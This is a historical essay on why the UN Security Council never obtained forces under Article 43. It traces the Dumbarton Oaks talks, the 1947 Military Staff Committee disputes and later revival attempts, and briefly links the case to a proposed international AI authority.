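# Why the United Nations never acquired standing military forces, and what that implies for a global AI authority

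## What the Charter promised and the different ways to supply force

The United Nations (UN) is an organisation of states that the Allied powers of the Second World War set up in 1945, mainly to keep international peace. Its founding treaty, the United Nations Charter, gives the Security Council the power to order military action against a country that threatens or attacks others. In more than eighty years, the Council has never had soldiers of its own. According to the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, a page of the official guide to the Council's practice, the Council instead authorises peacekeeping operations, multinational forces or regional organisations to use force. The soldiers in blue helmets who patrol ceasefire lines belong to national armies, and their governments lend them to the UN.

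The drafters of the Charter expected the Council to have troops available. Article 43 required every member to negotiate a treaty placing forces at the Council's disposal, but no member ever concluded one. The great powers never promised the UN an army of its own, although the failure of Article 43 led to the common story that they promised one and then withheld it. The error matters to anyone drawing lessons from the case, including people who propose an international authority to set and enforce limits on the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Such an authority would also have no army and would have to deal with states that do.

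### The Council and the veto

The Security Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent: China, France, Russia (which took over the Soviet Union's seat), the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Assembly can recommend measures to keep the peace, but the Council can order them, because under Article 25 all members agree to carry out the Council's decisions.

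Under Article 27, a Security Council decision needs nine votes, and on all matters except procedure these must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". Any one of the five permanent members can therefore block such a decision by voting against it. This power is known as the veto, although the word does not appear in the Charter.

As an exception, states that are parties to a dispute must abstain, but only from votes under Chapter VI of the Charter, on peaceful settlement, and under one paragraph about settling local disputes through regional bodies. The exception does not apply to Chapter VII, which contains the powers of enforcement. A permanent member that has attacked its neighbour can therefore veto enforcement action against itself.

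### Articles 42 to 47 and Article 106

Under Chapter VII, the Council first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport links or diplomatic relations. If it considers these inadequate, Article 42 allows it to take whatever action by air, sea or land forces is necessary to maintain or restore peace. Such action may include a blockade, and the forces the article refers to are those "of Members of the United Nations".

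Under Article 43, all members undertake to make armed forces, assistance and facilities (including rights of passage) available to the Council on its call, but only in accordance with a special agreement. This is a separate treaty between the Council and a member or group of members. The Council has to open the negotiation. The agreement then sets the numbers and types of troops, their degree of readiness, their general location and the facilities the state will provide, and the state ratifies it by its own constitutional procedure. Until an agreement is ratified, the Council has no forces to call on. The Charter sets no minimum contribution and no deadline beyond "as soon as possible", so a state that joined the UN in 1945 had agreed to negotiate but had not yet committed any troops.

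A country without a seat on the Council might fear that others would send its soldiers to war. Article 44 addresses this fear by requiring the Council to invite such a country, before calling on its troops, to take part in decisions about their use. Under Article 45, members were to hold national air-force contingents "immediately available" for joint operations, at a strength and readiness that the Council would set within the limits of the special agreements.

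Articles 46 and 47 assign the planning to a Military Staff Committee, made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff or their representatives. The committee still exists but has never directed a force. Under the Council, it was responsible for "strategic direction", which in ordinary military usage means setting a campaign's aims and allocating forces to it. Article 47 has one sentence on command, the giving of orders to units, and it leaves who would lead the troops to be decided later.

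Article 106 covers the period before the special agreements take effect. Until the Council judges that it has enough of them to begin work under Article 42, the article requires the five powers only to consult one another, and other members where necessary, about joint action on the organisation's behalf. Members never concluded the agreements, and Article 106 is still in the Charter.

None of these articles lets the Council enlist anyone, although the Charter does let the UN employ its own civilian staff. Articles 97 to 101 create a Secretariat whose staff the Secretary-General appoints, and Article 100 forbids those officials to take instructions from any government. The drafters knew how to write rules for an international service loyal to the UN, but they wrote them only for administrators, not for soldiers.

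The permanent members read the Charter the same way once they began to negotiate. The United Nations' *Article 43*, an entry in the official record of how UN organs have applied the Charter, reprints the draft principles that the Military Staff Committee produced in April 1947. One principle, which the Council provisionally adopted without discussion, was that the forces would consist of units that states normally maintained in their own armed forces. Another was that nobody would urge a state to enlarge its forces for the purpose. The talks broke down over other questions.

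### Standing, standby, coalition, peacekeeping

Much of the confusion about a "UN army" arises because people use the phrase for several different arrangements. The UN has never had a standing force, meaning troops that an international body recruits, pays and commands itself, and that exist before any crisis.

A standby force consists of national units that governments have named in advance for international use but keep at home under their own command. Article 43 would have created a strict form of standby force, because each state's ratified agreement would have obliged it to answer the Council's call. Later schemes were looser. *United Nations Peace Operations and Prospects for a Standby Force* (Scheffer 1995) quotes a UN briefing on one that relied on "conditional offers" of troops and equipment that remained in their home countries.

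An authorised coalition is a group of states that uses force under its own command with the Council's permission. Scheffer gives the example of Somalia, where the UN's operation deployed late in 1992. By December thousands of people were dying of starvation, and the United States got the Council to authorise a large multinational force under American leadership.

Finally, in peacekeeping, national contingents deploy under UN direction, in principle with the host country's consent and with force limited mainly to self-defence.

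| Arrangement | Who recruits | Who pays | Who commands | Who can withdraw the troops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing force | The international body | The international body, from its members' contributions | The international body | The international body alone |
| Standby force | National governments | The home state while the troops wait; the Charter has no specific rule for the cost of using them | The home state until the call; the Charter left the rest open | Under a loose pledge, the home state; under Article 43, it would have depended on the special agreement |
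| Authorised coalition | National governments | As a rule, the participating states | The coalition, usually through its leading state | Each participating state |
| Peacekeeping | National governments | Mostly the whole UN membership, through assessed contributions (shares that members have a legal duty to pay) | A UN commander assigns tasks (operational control); the home state keeps full command, including discipline and recall | Each home state |

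The entries in the last column depend on when a government consents. With a standing force, it consents once, when it helps to create and fund the body, and afterwards it has no units there to call home (though it can still stop paying or vote against a deployment). Under Article 43, a government would have given its main consent at ratification, perhaps years before any crisis. The permanent members disagreed about how firmly that would bind a state. In 1947 China and France wanted a right to take units back for self-defence or in a national emergency, and the other three did not accept their text. In a coalition or a peacekeeping operation, or under a loose standby pledge, each government decides anew when the crisis comes and it can see what taking part will demand.

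The usual argument for deciding earlier is speed. This is a valid argument, but troops on loan can sometimes deploy quickly too. Scheffer notes that a UN force in the Middle East deployed 600 men within forty-eight hours in 1973, and that several companies of troops reached the Congo in two days in 1960. He attributes this to political will and an ability to move quickly in those circumstances.

### The choice at Dumbarton Oaks

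The Allies already knew of proposals for a truly international force when they planned the UN. According to Time's *Freedom from Attack*, France submitted detailed plans for an international police force three times: at the Versailles peace conference after the First World War, to the League of Nations (the UN's predecessor) in 1923, and at the Disarmament Conference of 1932. Other governments took no official interest. In Britain, Lord Davies founded the New Commonwealth Society, which wanted an international air police twice as strong as the strongest national air force. Winston Churchill became president of the society's British section in 1936.

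Two of the three main powers had rejected an international police force by the time the talks began. In mid-June 1944, President Roosevelt called for an association of sovereign states backed by force, but opposed both a superstate and an international police force, according to a press report in *American Victory* (Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers). The British memorandum also rejected a police force, according to a dispatch in *World Security League* (Papers Past). It proposed building a joint military staff out of the British-American Combined Chiefs of Staff, and this joint staff is recognisably the later Military Staff Committee.

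The conference opened in August 1944 at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington. The Americans, British and Soviets met first. China took part in a second round without the Soviet Union, which was then neutral in the war with Japan. According to Scheffer, the four powers examined in detail whether the UN should have a permanent force, decided against it, and opted for national forces on call.

The Soviet government came nearest to asking for a standing force. It wanted an international air force, but accounts differ on what that meant. *International Air Corps*, an August 1944 newspaper report in Papers Past, described a corps of volunteers from all nations who would carry out the instructions of the new organisation's executive council. That would have been a standing force, at least in the air. Andrei Gromyko, the ambassador who led the Soviet delegation, described something different to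 Edward Stettinius, who led the American one. Stettinius recorded in *Extracts From the Personal Diary of the Under Secretary of State* that he asked whether Gromyko meant a force with a new uniform and special insignia on its aircraft, under an officer of the council. Gromyko replied, "Not at all". He meant British, Soviet and American planes flying together under one Allied command, and he thought of troops and ships in the same way. This appealed because the council could use these forces without waiting days for a government's authorisation.

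Gromyko's explanation deserves more weight than a second-hand report of an unpublished plan, though it may not cover everything Moscow wanted. Stettinius's *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State* describes a meeting of the military subcommittee at which the American Admiral Willson proposed that each state keep a fixed quota of air, sea and land forces ready to move on the council's order. The British agreed. The Soviet officers asked whether this would exclude an international air corps under the council's direct control. The Americans answered that their formula was more comprehensive because it also covered armies and navies, and the Soviet side asked for a few days to think.

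A. D. Rothman, who covered the talks for the *Sydney Morning Herald*, listed three American objections to the air force: the United States could not surrender command of its units to an international commander, the loyalty of national air units to an international body might be doubtful, and aircraft can only destroy, whereas retaking stolen territory requires infantry. Stettinius had also told Gromyko that the American constitution might not let the council use American forces at a moment's notice.

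The first of Rothman's objections is hard to reconcile with Willson's formula, under which a warning order would fix the time when national forces came directly under the council's command. The conference postponed the problem. Its proposals of 7 October 1944, available in Teaching American History's *Dumbarton Oaks* (1944), leave questions of command for later, in nearly the same words as Article 47 of the Charter. They also replace the air corps with "national air force contingents", as in Article 45. The following year, the Charter left ownership of the troops unchanged but altered some of the procedures. Under the 1944 text, the members would have concluded the special agreements among themselves, subject to the Council's approval. Article 43 made the Council a party to the agreements and gave it the initiative. Article 44, which gives the countries that supply troops a voice, was also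 new.

Geib, writing on the American-Soviet dispute over peacekeeping, puts national sovereignty at the core of both powers' attitudes to an international force. The veto largely explains why either would accept a call on its troops. Gromyko insisted at Dumbarton Oaks that the great powers must be unanimous even when one of them was a party to the dispute. Stettinius objected that the American public would find it hard to accept a state voting on its own case. Time's *Week of Oct. 4, 1944* presents the demand as a Russian one, but Rothman reported that none of the three powers would give up what amounted to its right of self-defence if a majority declared it the aggressor. The conference left the voting rule unsettled, and Britain accepted a proposal of Roosevelt's in January 1945, as the U.S. Department of State's *List of papers* records. Under the rule in the Charter, a permanent member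 could put troops on call and still veto any Council decision to send them somewhere. Other countries had only the invitation under Article 44 to take part in the Council's decisions about using their troops.

The system that failed after 1945 was therefore a standby system, and the UN did not lose an army it once had. If every member had signed and ratified a special agreement, the Council could have called on units that wore national uniforms and stayed on national payrolls. It could have used them only when none of the five permanent members objected, and under a chain of command that nobody had yet designed.

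## The Article 43 negotiations of 1946 to 1948

The Military Staff Committee, with a delegation from each permanent member, first met in London on 3 February 1946. On 16 February the Security Council asked it, as its first task, to examine Article 43 from the military point of view and recommend how to carry it out. The committee decided to write general principles for the UN's forces and to postpone further action until the Council had approved them, although one subcommittee started on a standard form for the special agreements.

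In December 1946 the General Assembly asked the Council to speed up the work, and in February 1947 the Council gave the committee until 30 April to report. The committee met the deadline with a report of 41 articles. *The Security Council*, a chapter of the UN yearbook for 1946–47, records that the five delegations agreed on 25 of them and disagreed on the other 16. The report did not address who would pay for the forces.

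The eleven-member Council took up the report on 4 June. Herschel Johnson, the deputy American representative, ruled out a standing force in his opening speech, printed in the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947). He argued that the UN was not a world government and so could not have permanent forces in the sense that a nation has them. By his account, the founders chose to promise national contingents in advance because the League of Nations had relied on each member to act by itself.

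The Council then considered the report at five meetings between 18 and 30 June, according to the UN Security Council's *Summary Statement by the Secretary-General* (1947). It provisionally adopted the 25 agreed articles, some with small amendments, but discussed only one of the 16 disputed articles.

### What the five delegations agreed

Under the agreed articles, states would lend units they already had, and these should be their best trained and equipped. The permanent members would supply most of the force at first, and other countries would add to it later. A country that could not spare troops could offer facilities or other help instead. Each state would keep its own contingent supplied and hold a fixed level of reserves for it.

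The delegations agreed on several points about command that the Charter had not settled. Troops would stay under the exclusive command of their own state until the Council called for them, and would then come under the Council's control. Even then, each contingent would remain under its national discipline and a commander appointed by its government. The commander could communicate directly with that government "on all matters". A commander who disliked an order could therefore ask his government about it before carrying it out, and all five delegations accepted this.

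Fernand van Langenhove, the Belgian representative, wanted the wording to specify exactly when the UN would have troops. He pointed out that until the Council called for them, it would have no forces at its disposal, only national forces that governments had a duty to hold in reserve for an event that might never happen. The Council accepted his amendments to several articles on this ground.

Van Langenhove also had a more serious objection. The delegations had agreed that the "moral weight" behind any decision to use the forces would directly influence how large they needed to be. He took this to mean that the forces could be fairly small, since all five permanent members would have to agree to any decision and few states would dare to defy all five. But a system designed on that assumption would not work against a great power or a state acting for one, and he said these were the only wars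 likely to break the peace of the world. The veto already prevented the Council from acting in such wars, and the committee was now planning its forces accordingly. The Australian representative could find no substance in moral weight as a way of deciding how many troops to provide.

### Equal or comparable contributions

The Council discussed only one of the disputed articles, which concerned the shares of the permanent members. China, France, Britain and the United States proposed "comparable" contributions, which could differ widely in their land, sea and air components as long as they were of similar weight overall. The Soviet Union proposed contributions equal in both overall strength and composition, so if one permanent member gave a certain number of bombers, the other four would have to give the same number.

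This example uses invented states and numbers. The second column shows the forces that each of five states, A to E, can spare. To compare totals, the example counts one division, 100 aircraft or one aircraft carrier as one unit.

| State (invented) | Could supply | Most it gives under equality | Might give under comparable totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 divisions, 1,000 aircraft, 4 carriers | 3 divisions, 50 aircraft | 400 aircraft, 2 carriers |
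| B | 10 divisions, 600 aircraft | 3 divisions, 50 aircraft | 4 divisions, 200 aircraft |
| C | 3 divisions, 400 aircraft, 2 carriers | 3 divisions, 50 aircraft | 2 divisions, 300 aircraft, 1 carrier |
| D | 4 divisions, 200 aircraft | 3 divisions, 50 aircraft | 4 divisions, 200 aircraft |
| E | 6 divisions, 50 aircraft | 3 divisions, 50 aircraft | 6 divisions |
| Total | 27 divisions, 2,250 aircraft, 6 carriers | 15 divisions, 250 aircraft, no carriers | 16 divisions, 1,100 aircraft, 3 carriers |

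Under equality, the joint force can have at most five times as much of any component as the state with the least of it can give. State E has 50 aircraft, so the force has 250, although the five states own 2,250 between them. Three states have no carriers, so the force has none. Under comparable totals, each state in the example gives six units made up of whatever it has. The weakest state still limits the overall size, because D has only six units to give, but one state's shortage of aircraft no longer limits the number of aircraft in the whole force.

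The comparable rule would also have been difficult to apply. In the example, a carrier is assumed to be worth a division, but the four delegations' text included no such equivalence, so governments would have had to bargain over one.

The Soviet representative argued that the Charter gave all five permanent members the main responsibility for peace, so all five should contribute equally. He said comparable contributions would put some powerful states in a privileged position, and he saw no difficulty in supplying equal shares because the total would not be large. In the example, state A alone provides two of the three carriers and more than a third of the aircraft. A country in A's position would have a great deal of say over any operation far from land bases, and in 1947 the United States was the obvious candidate. Johnson said openly that the UN needed a mobile force able to strike quickly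 at long range, that the members who already had such forces should provide most of them, and that the others could make up their share with different units or with facilities.

The British representative replied that strict equality would give the Council the weakest possible force. Syria added that if equality was right for the great powers, it should apply to small ones too. Australia called this completely unsound.

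The Soviet text did allow exceptions. A permanent member could ask to depart from equality, and the Council could permit this by a special decision "in individual instances". State E, for example, could have asked to send more infantry in place of aircraft. But such a decision would presumably have been open to the veto, so any of the other four could have insisted on strict equality. The clause might have reconciled the two positions if the five had trusted one another to use it generously.

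### The force estimates of 30 June 1947

On 25 June, at Britain's suggestion, the Council asked the committee how large the whole force should be and what proportion the permanent members could supply in equal shares. The committee had five days and could not agree, so it sent back each delegation's view. Three delegations offered figures, and China supported the British ones.

| | France | United Kingdom (with China) | United States |
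|---|---|---|---|
| Divisions | 16 | 8–12 | 20 |
| Bombers | 775 | 600 | 1,250 |
| Fighters | 300 | 400 | 2,250 |
| Reconnaissance and other aircraft | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| All aircraft | 1,275 | 1,200 | 3,800 |
| Battleships | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Aircraft carriers | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Cruisers | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Destroyers | 18–24 | 24 | 84 |
| Submarines | 12 | 12 | 90 |

The American estimate differed from the others mainly in air and naval forces. The United States wanted about three times as many aircraft as Britain or France, and its total excluded transport planes. The American delegation justified this by citing the need to act promptly anywhere in the world. The French said they had aimed for a force big enough to halt any conflict without becoming too heavy a burden, and that a comparison with the landings of the Second World War would show that their figures were realistic.

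All four delegations said their numbers were tentative and did not commit their governments. The Australian representative had to ask whether the totals covered contributions from the permanent members alone or from all members. The French figures covered all members, since France expected the five permanent members to provide three-quarters of the force.

The Soviet delegation gave no estimate, holding that the Council had to decide the general principles first. Its representative asked how an official organ could study proposals that their own authors called unofficial. The Americans also doubted that any authoritative estimate was possible before the Council had resolved the disputes, but they submitted figures because most delegations wished to do so.

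The Soviet delegation held that the five permanent members should supply the major portion of the force in equal shares. China thought that practically none of it could be supplied that way, and the United States thought that no appreciable part could. The Polish representative said he was puzzled how anyone could draw this conclusion from the figures. He had a point, because the table lists the forces that each delegation thought necessary and doesn't show what each country could spare. The British replied that five identical contributions would never add up to any of these totals, and that nobody needed to work out individual capacities to see this.

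### Bases, location and withdrawal

The remaining disputes appear in the annotated report in the United Nations' published record of Article 43. Several concerned where the troops would be stationed when they were not fighting, an issue on which American and Soviet interests differed widely.

China, Britain and the United States wanted every special agreement to include a general guarantee that the Council's forces could use a member's available bases. France preferred each agreement to name the bases, with further agreements if more were needed. The Soviet text mentioned assistance, facilities and rights of passage, but not bases. Johnson told the Council that American forces in the recent war could not have struck at the enemy without nearby bases, and that they had to develop floating bases where they lacked land bases in the Pacific. He wanted a system of bases around the world. The Soviet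 delegation also rejected a clause by which a state would keep its sovereignty and command over any base it offered, although the clause seems to protect the host.

The same three delegations would have let each state keep its earmarked units in any territory or waters to which it had a legal right of access. France proposed a longer list of permitted places, including strategic areas under UN trusteeship. The Soviet Union wanted the units to stay within their own country's frontiers, except for troops occupying former enemy states. Under the Soviet proposal, a government could not have counted forces based in friendly countries towards its contribution without bringing them home. Johnson considered the worldwide spread of members' troops a natural advantage that the UN should use and not limit by "artificial restrictions".

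The Soviet text would have required troops to return to their own countries within 30 to 90 days after an operation, unless the Council decided otherwise. The other four permanent members wanted them withdrawn "as soon as possible", on dates set by the Council. Under the Soviet text, a single veto could block an extension, and the troops would have to leave. A veto under the four-power text could instead stop the Council from setting a date, so there would be no deadline to enforce. The Soviet delegation also wanted a further limit of thirty days for forces that stayed behind in places lent to them for transit or stationing.

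The Soviet Union proposed giving the Council more authority over national air contingents than the other four permanent members wanted. Its text stayed close to Article 45 of the Charter and let the Council decide the contingents' strength and readiness. The other four wanted their strength to be negotiated with each state, as for any other unit. At Dumbarton Oaks, the Soviet Union had shown a similar interest in an air force that the Council could call on directly.

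### Recall and the supreme commander

China and France proposed letting a state take back its units in "national emergencies", with a promise to resume its obligations as soon as possible afterwards. Nobody defined the term, so a government could have claimed an emergency whenever it disliked an operation.

Self-defence caused less trouble. On 26 June 1947, in a unanimous reply to a question from the Council about another article, the committee stated that nothing in that article impaired a state's right to use all or any of its forces in self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter. The Council attached part of this reply to the report as its accepted interpretation, but left out the sentence on self-defence. The five had therefore come closer on recall than their rival positions suggest, but had not settled whether a state could withdraw units for reasons short of an attack.

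The dispute over a supreme commander was smaller still. China, the Soviet Union and the United States proposed letting the Council appoint an overall commander for the length of an operation. France and Britain agreed, but also wanted the option of separate commanders-in-chief for land, sea and air forces under him. Neither text included a rule for choosing the overall commander's nationality, which would probably have been harder to settle.

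### How the talks ended

The Council adjourned its debate on 15 July 1947 without agreeing on contributions. The subject stayed on its list of pending matters, but the Council did not take it up again.

The committee carried on for another year. The Soviet general A. F. Vasiliev, then its chairman, described this work to the Council's president in *Letter dated 2 July 1948* (Vasiliev, 1948). He wrote that all five delegations, including the Soviet one, had submitted estimates by 31 July 1947, but he gave no figures. A subcommittee then tried to reconcile the estimates in informal debate and reported on 23 December. The full committee spent the first half of 1948 on this report.

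Vasiliev told the Council that the committee could not finish reviewing the forces or make further progress towards the special agreements until the Council resolved the disagreements in the April 1947 report. A year earlier, the Council had asked for estimates to help it resolve those same disagreements. Each body was now waiting for the other, and the same five governments had to agree in both. There were no numbers to put in the form for the special agreements, and the Council never opened negotiations with any member.

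### The American army's private reasoning

In September 1947, while the subcommittee was at work, Secretary of State George Marshall asked the American officers on the committee to justify the size of the contribution they proposed. Lieutenant General Matthew Ridgway, the army's representative, answered in a secret paper to General Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff. *Memorandum by the United States Army Representative* (Ridgway, 1947) recommended a corps of two divisions, or 50,000 to 60,000 soldiers. He wanted the smallest army unit that would suit American power and prestige, fight effectively for long periods and provide the medical, postal and other services that Americans expected for their troops, and a single division could not do all this.

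Two divisions were a tenth of the twenty that the American delegation had proposed in June. On the British estimate of 8 to 12 divisions, they would have been between a sixth and a quarter of the force. Under the comparable principle, the United States expected to give more at sea and in the air than on land, so its seemingly modest share of the divisions does not prove bad faith.

Ridgway wanted to keep the contingent small because the United States could lose the use of it. Once Congress had approved it, as American law required for any special agreement, and the Council had called for it, the Council could send it anywhere. The United States would then have to "write it off" from the forces available, even if its own interests demanded using it elsewhere. Johnson had told the Council in June that the interests of the UN as a whole must come before those of any single nation, but the army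 was planning to limit how many American forces that principle could tie up.

Ridgway argued against going below a corps because of who would command the American troops. A corps would have a senior American general, answerable directly to Washington and subject only to the operational control of an Allied commander-in-chief. A lone division would almost certainly serve under an intermediate foreign commander. Ridgway expected a Russian in that position to show a brutal disregard for American lives and for civilians in the combat area. American public opinion might then force a withdrawal, and the operation could collapse.

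### Cold War hostility or a lasting reluctance

The usual explanation for the failure is the Cold War, and the report of April 1947 strongly supports it. In eleven of the sixteen disputed articles, the Soviet delegation stood alone against the other four. In two more, on bases and location, France also had its own text, but no other delegation supported the Soviet position. The subjects in dispute also fit this explanation, since the Soviet Union had reason to fear what the Western powers would do with the UN's permission for overseas bases, troops stationed abroad and long stays after an operation. Ridgway's remarks about a Russian commander show that the suspicion was mutual.

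The other three articles divided the five permanent members differently. China and France wanted the right to recall their forces, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opposed. France sided with the Soviet Union on how a state might get help with supplies, and the Soviet Union sided with the United States and China on the supreme commander. None of these disagreements was the one that stopped the Council, so they matter less than those over the other thirteen articles, but they show that governments on the same side of the Cold War also differed over how far to bind themselves.

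Ridgway's central argument suggests a reluctance that did not depend on the Soviet Union. A state with a limited army loses the use of any troops it lends, even if it badly needs them elsewhere. This would be true in any decade and for most countries. The same concern lies behind the French and Chinese clause on emergencies. Attempts to revive the Military Staff Committee after 1987 also produced no special agreement, even though East–West relations thawed in the late 1980s, which suggests that East–West hostility was not the only obstacle.

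Yet reluctance is a poor explanation for the breakdown of 1947. Ridgway advised Marshall to contribute at least 50,000 soldiers, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had approved the army's contribution, and the United States kept pressing the Council to complete the work. The public pressure is weak evidence of American willingness, since a government can safely urge a treaty that it expects a rival to block. A secret paper planning the contribution is better evidence, although it comes from one officer in one government. The only evidence of Soviet intentions here is the texts that the Soviet delegation proposed.

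Most plausibly, hostility between the powers decided when and where the talks stopped, while reluctance to commit forces would have kept any agreements small and full of safeguards, and helps explain why none have been concluded since. If the Soviet Union had accepted comparable contributions in June 1947, that would have settled the article on shares. It would also have settled two articles on the size of the force, both of which the Soviet delegation had accepted on condition that contributions be equal. Thirteen disputed articles would have remained, and the special agreements themselves would still have had to be negotiated after that.

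## The Military Staff Committee and the attempts to revive it

Article 47 made the Military Staff Committee the Security Council's military adviser and gave it strategic direction of the Council's forces. After the Article 43 talks stopped in 1948, the committee had no forces to direct and no prospect of getting any, but its members kept meeting. The Soviet Union tried to revive the committee's role in directing forces in 1990, when conditions for doing so were probably the best since the Second World War. The United States responded coolly, and Britain refused.

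### Strategic direction and command in the field

Strategic direction covers a campaign's aims and the forces assigned to it, while field commanders give the orders to carry out the campaign. In the Second World War, the British-American Combined Chiefs of Staff, working with Roosevelt and Churchill, decided that Allied armies would land in France in 1944 and divided the available landing craft between France and the Mediterranean. General Eisenhower commanded the landing and decided to postpone it by a day because of bad weather.

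If the committee had directed a naval blockade, the five chiefs of staff would have decided the area to patrol, the number of ships and how many each navy would supply. An admiral would have decided which ship stopped which tanker, because Article 47 gives the committee no authority over such decisions.

The Charter contains no voting rule for the committee, and in practice it acts only when all five members agree. This would constrain a war much more than the Council veto does. A permanent member can veto an operation before it starts, but once the Council has authorised one without a time limit, that member can't end it alone, because ending it would take a new resolution, which the others could veto. Under the committee's direction, every major decision would need all five to agree again, so one unhappy government could hold up reinforcements while the troops were fighting. The five would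 also have to plan together, which means telling rivals what their forces can and cannot do.

The Combined Chiefs of Staff also worked by agreement, and they helped win the Second World War. But they served only two governments, which had the same enemies, and Roosevelt and Churchill could settle the chiefs' disagreements. If the Military Staff Committee is deadlocked, the only body above it is the Security Council, where the same five states have vetoes.

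The argument for unanimity is that majority voting would be worse for any country supplying troops. Three of the five permanent members could outvote the United States and send American divisions into a battle that the American government thought hopeless. Ridgway's 1947 memorandum shows how reluctant the American army was to commit even two divisions when its government had a veto, and it would surely have offered fewer without one.

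This is a good argument for giving each state a veto over its own units. Unanimity in the committee goes further by giving each of the five permanent members a veto over everybody's units. In a coalition, a government that dislikes the plan can keep its own troops out while the others carry on. Unanimity also doesn't protect countries that supply troops but have no permanent seat. Under Article 47, the committee invites them only when its work requires their participation.

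### Meetings without forces

The committee's rules require it to meet at least once every fourteen days. In 1990 the British Foreign Office minister Douglas Hogg told the House of Commons that it had met "formally and briefly" about twice a month since 1945, though the meetings actually began in 1946 (Hansard, 1990). The meetings were secret, and the chair rotated monthly among the permanent members.

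In 1992 an opposition MP, Martin O'Neill, asked the government what actions had resulted from the committee's meetings since 1981. The defence minister, Archie Hamilton, replied, according to Hansard, that the committee had been useful for exchanging information about warships during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91. He mentioned nothing from the 1980s, when the committee, meeting twice a month, must have met more than two hundred times.

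Continuing to meet was easier than abolishing the committee, which would take a Charter amendment ratified by two-thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members. The officers also had other work. According to the U.S. Mission to the United Nations, the American team represents the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the committee and advises the American ambassador on UN peacekeeping.

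### The Soviet proposals

In September 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, published *The Reality and Guarantees of a Secure World* in Pravda and Izvestia. That December the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vladimir Petrovsky, proposed reviving the Military Staff Committee. A year later, *Mikhail Gorbachev's Address to the 43rd UN General Assembly 1988* described the article as his thoughts on the UN's problems and said that the organisation needed all its members to participate actively. The committee was still dormant when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990.

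All five permanent members condemned the invasion and voted for a trade embargo on Iraq. Warships from several countries were soon gathering in the Gulf, and someone had to coordinate them. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, suggested to James Baker, the American secretary of state, that the committee do it. Baker had wanted to use NATO, the Western military alliance, but the other members' foreign ministers had turned him down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Command May Be Revived to Enforce Sanctions*. An American under-secretary of state then discussed the Soviet idea with diplomats from the other four powers for almost an hour.

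The proposal would have helped Washington, because a UN committee would have quieted objections from France, Canada and the Soviet Union, which had questioned whether the United States could legally stop ships on its own. But President Bush told reporters the same afternoon that he was only "somewhat open-minded". He said the United States already had the legal authority it needed and that a UN flag was not essential.

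An official at the American mission to the UN more bluntly doubted that the Pentagon would hand over 100,000 men "to the command of some Swedish general". The worry was reasonable because the five powers had never settled which country a commander would come from, although Sweden had no seat on the committee and the Charter gave the committee strategic direction, not command. The same official asked how anyone would stop the mechanism once it started.

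The French government set a different condition. It would join American and British ships in intercepting merchant vessels only if the Council authorised the operation, which the Council could do without the committee directing anything. The Soviet Union also said it would take part in a blockade only under UN auspices.

On 25 August the Council passed Resolution 665, which called on states with ships in the area to enforce the embargo. It asked them to coordinate through the committee's mechanisms "as appropriate", which let those states decide how much to use the committee. Hogg told the Commons that by mid-November members of the committee had held five ad hoc meetings to exchange information on the crisis, separately from the formal meetings.

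When the United States agreed to a meeting of the committee that autumn, Thatcher opposed it because it had "no agenda or purpose", according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Gulf War*, an archive entry for a telegram from the British mission in New York. Her objection to one meeting is weak evidence of what she thought about joint direction in general.

Her successor's government was clearer about the committee after the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait early in 1991 with the Council's permission but under its own command. In February 1992 Lord Kennet asked whether ministers favoured reviving the committee or preferred a system in which the Council in effect empowered the American president. The Earl of Caithness replied for the government that he saw no case at present for activating the committee in its original role (Hansard, 1992). He said that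 leaving command and control with the contributing and host countries had been a significant factor in the "efficiency and despatch" of the Kuwait operation. The following month Hamilton also ruled out formal activation under Article 47, though he was happy to keep the committee for informal contacts between the five permanent members.

Caithness could cite a successful war, but nobody had tried to run a campaign through the committee, so the coalition's victory can't show how much slower the committee would have been. It does show that the countries with the most troops could manage without the committee.

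### What the Gulf crisis tested

In the 1940s, hostility between the great powers was hard to separate from a second obstacle, their reluctance to share control of their forces. By August 1990 much of the hostility had gone. Bush called American-Soviet cooperation the most remarkable element of the crisis and said that five years earlier the main worry would have been what the Soviets might do. Moscow was now asking for joint direction, and the task was only to enforce an embargo that all five supported. If the Cold War had been the only obstacle, the United States and Britain should have had little reason to hold back.

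Apart from any distrust of Moscow, the United States had a reason to resist the 1990 proposal. It had by far the largest force in the Gulf, but its general would have had only one voice in five on the committee, which a Soviet general happened to be chairing that August. In 1947 the Soviet Union had wanted the permanent members to contribute equally, whereas the 1990 proposal would have given them an equal say over very unequal contributions. Washington could get most of the political benefit of UN support from a Council resolution and keep control of its own ships, so it had little more to gain from the committee.

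This is decent evidence that an easing of hostility was not enough, but it comes from a single crisis. Relations had been good for only a few years, and some distrust must have remained. The committee had done nothing of substance for four decades, so a government could sensibly refuse to test it during an emergency and still accept joint direction by an experienced staff. No such staff existed, however, and the British refusals of 1992 came after the emergency, when there was time to build one. That year Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali asked the Council in *An Agenda for Peace* to open the Article 43 negotiations with the committee's support, again without success.

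### The proposal to abolish it

In 2004 the High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change proposed deleting Article 47 and every other reference to the committee from the Charter. Secretary-General Kofi Annan had asked the panel, made up of sixteen former ministers, diplomats and officials, to review the whole system of collective security. The panel considered the job that the founders had given the five chiefs of staff out of date, and wanted the Council to get better military advice in another way.

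The panel included one person from each of the five permanent members. The American was Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser during the Gulf crisis, and the Briton was David Hannay, ambassador to the UN for most of it. They served as individuals and could not commit their governments.

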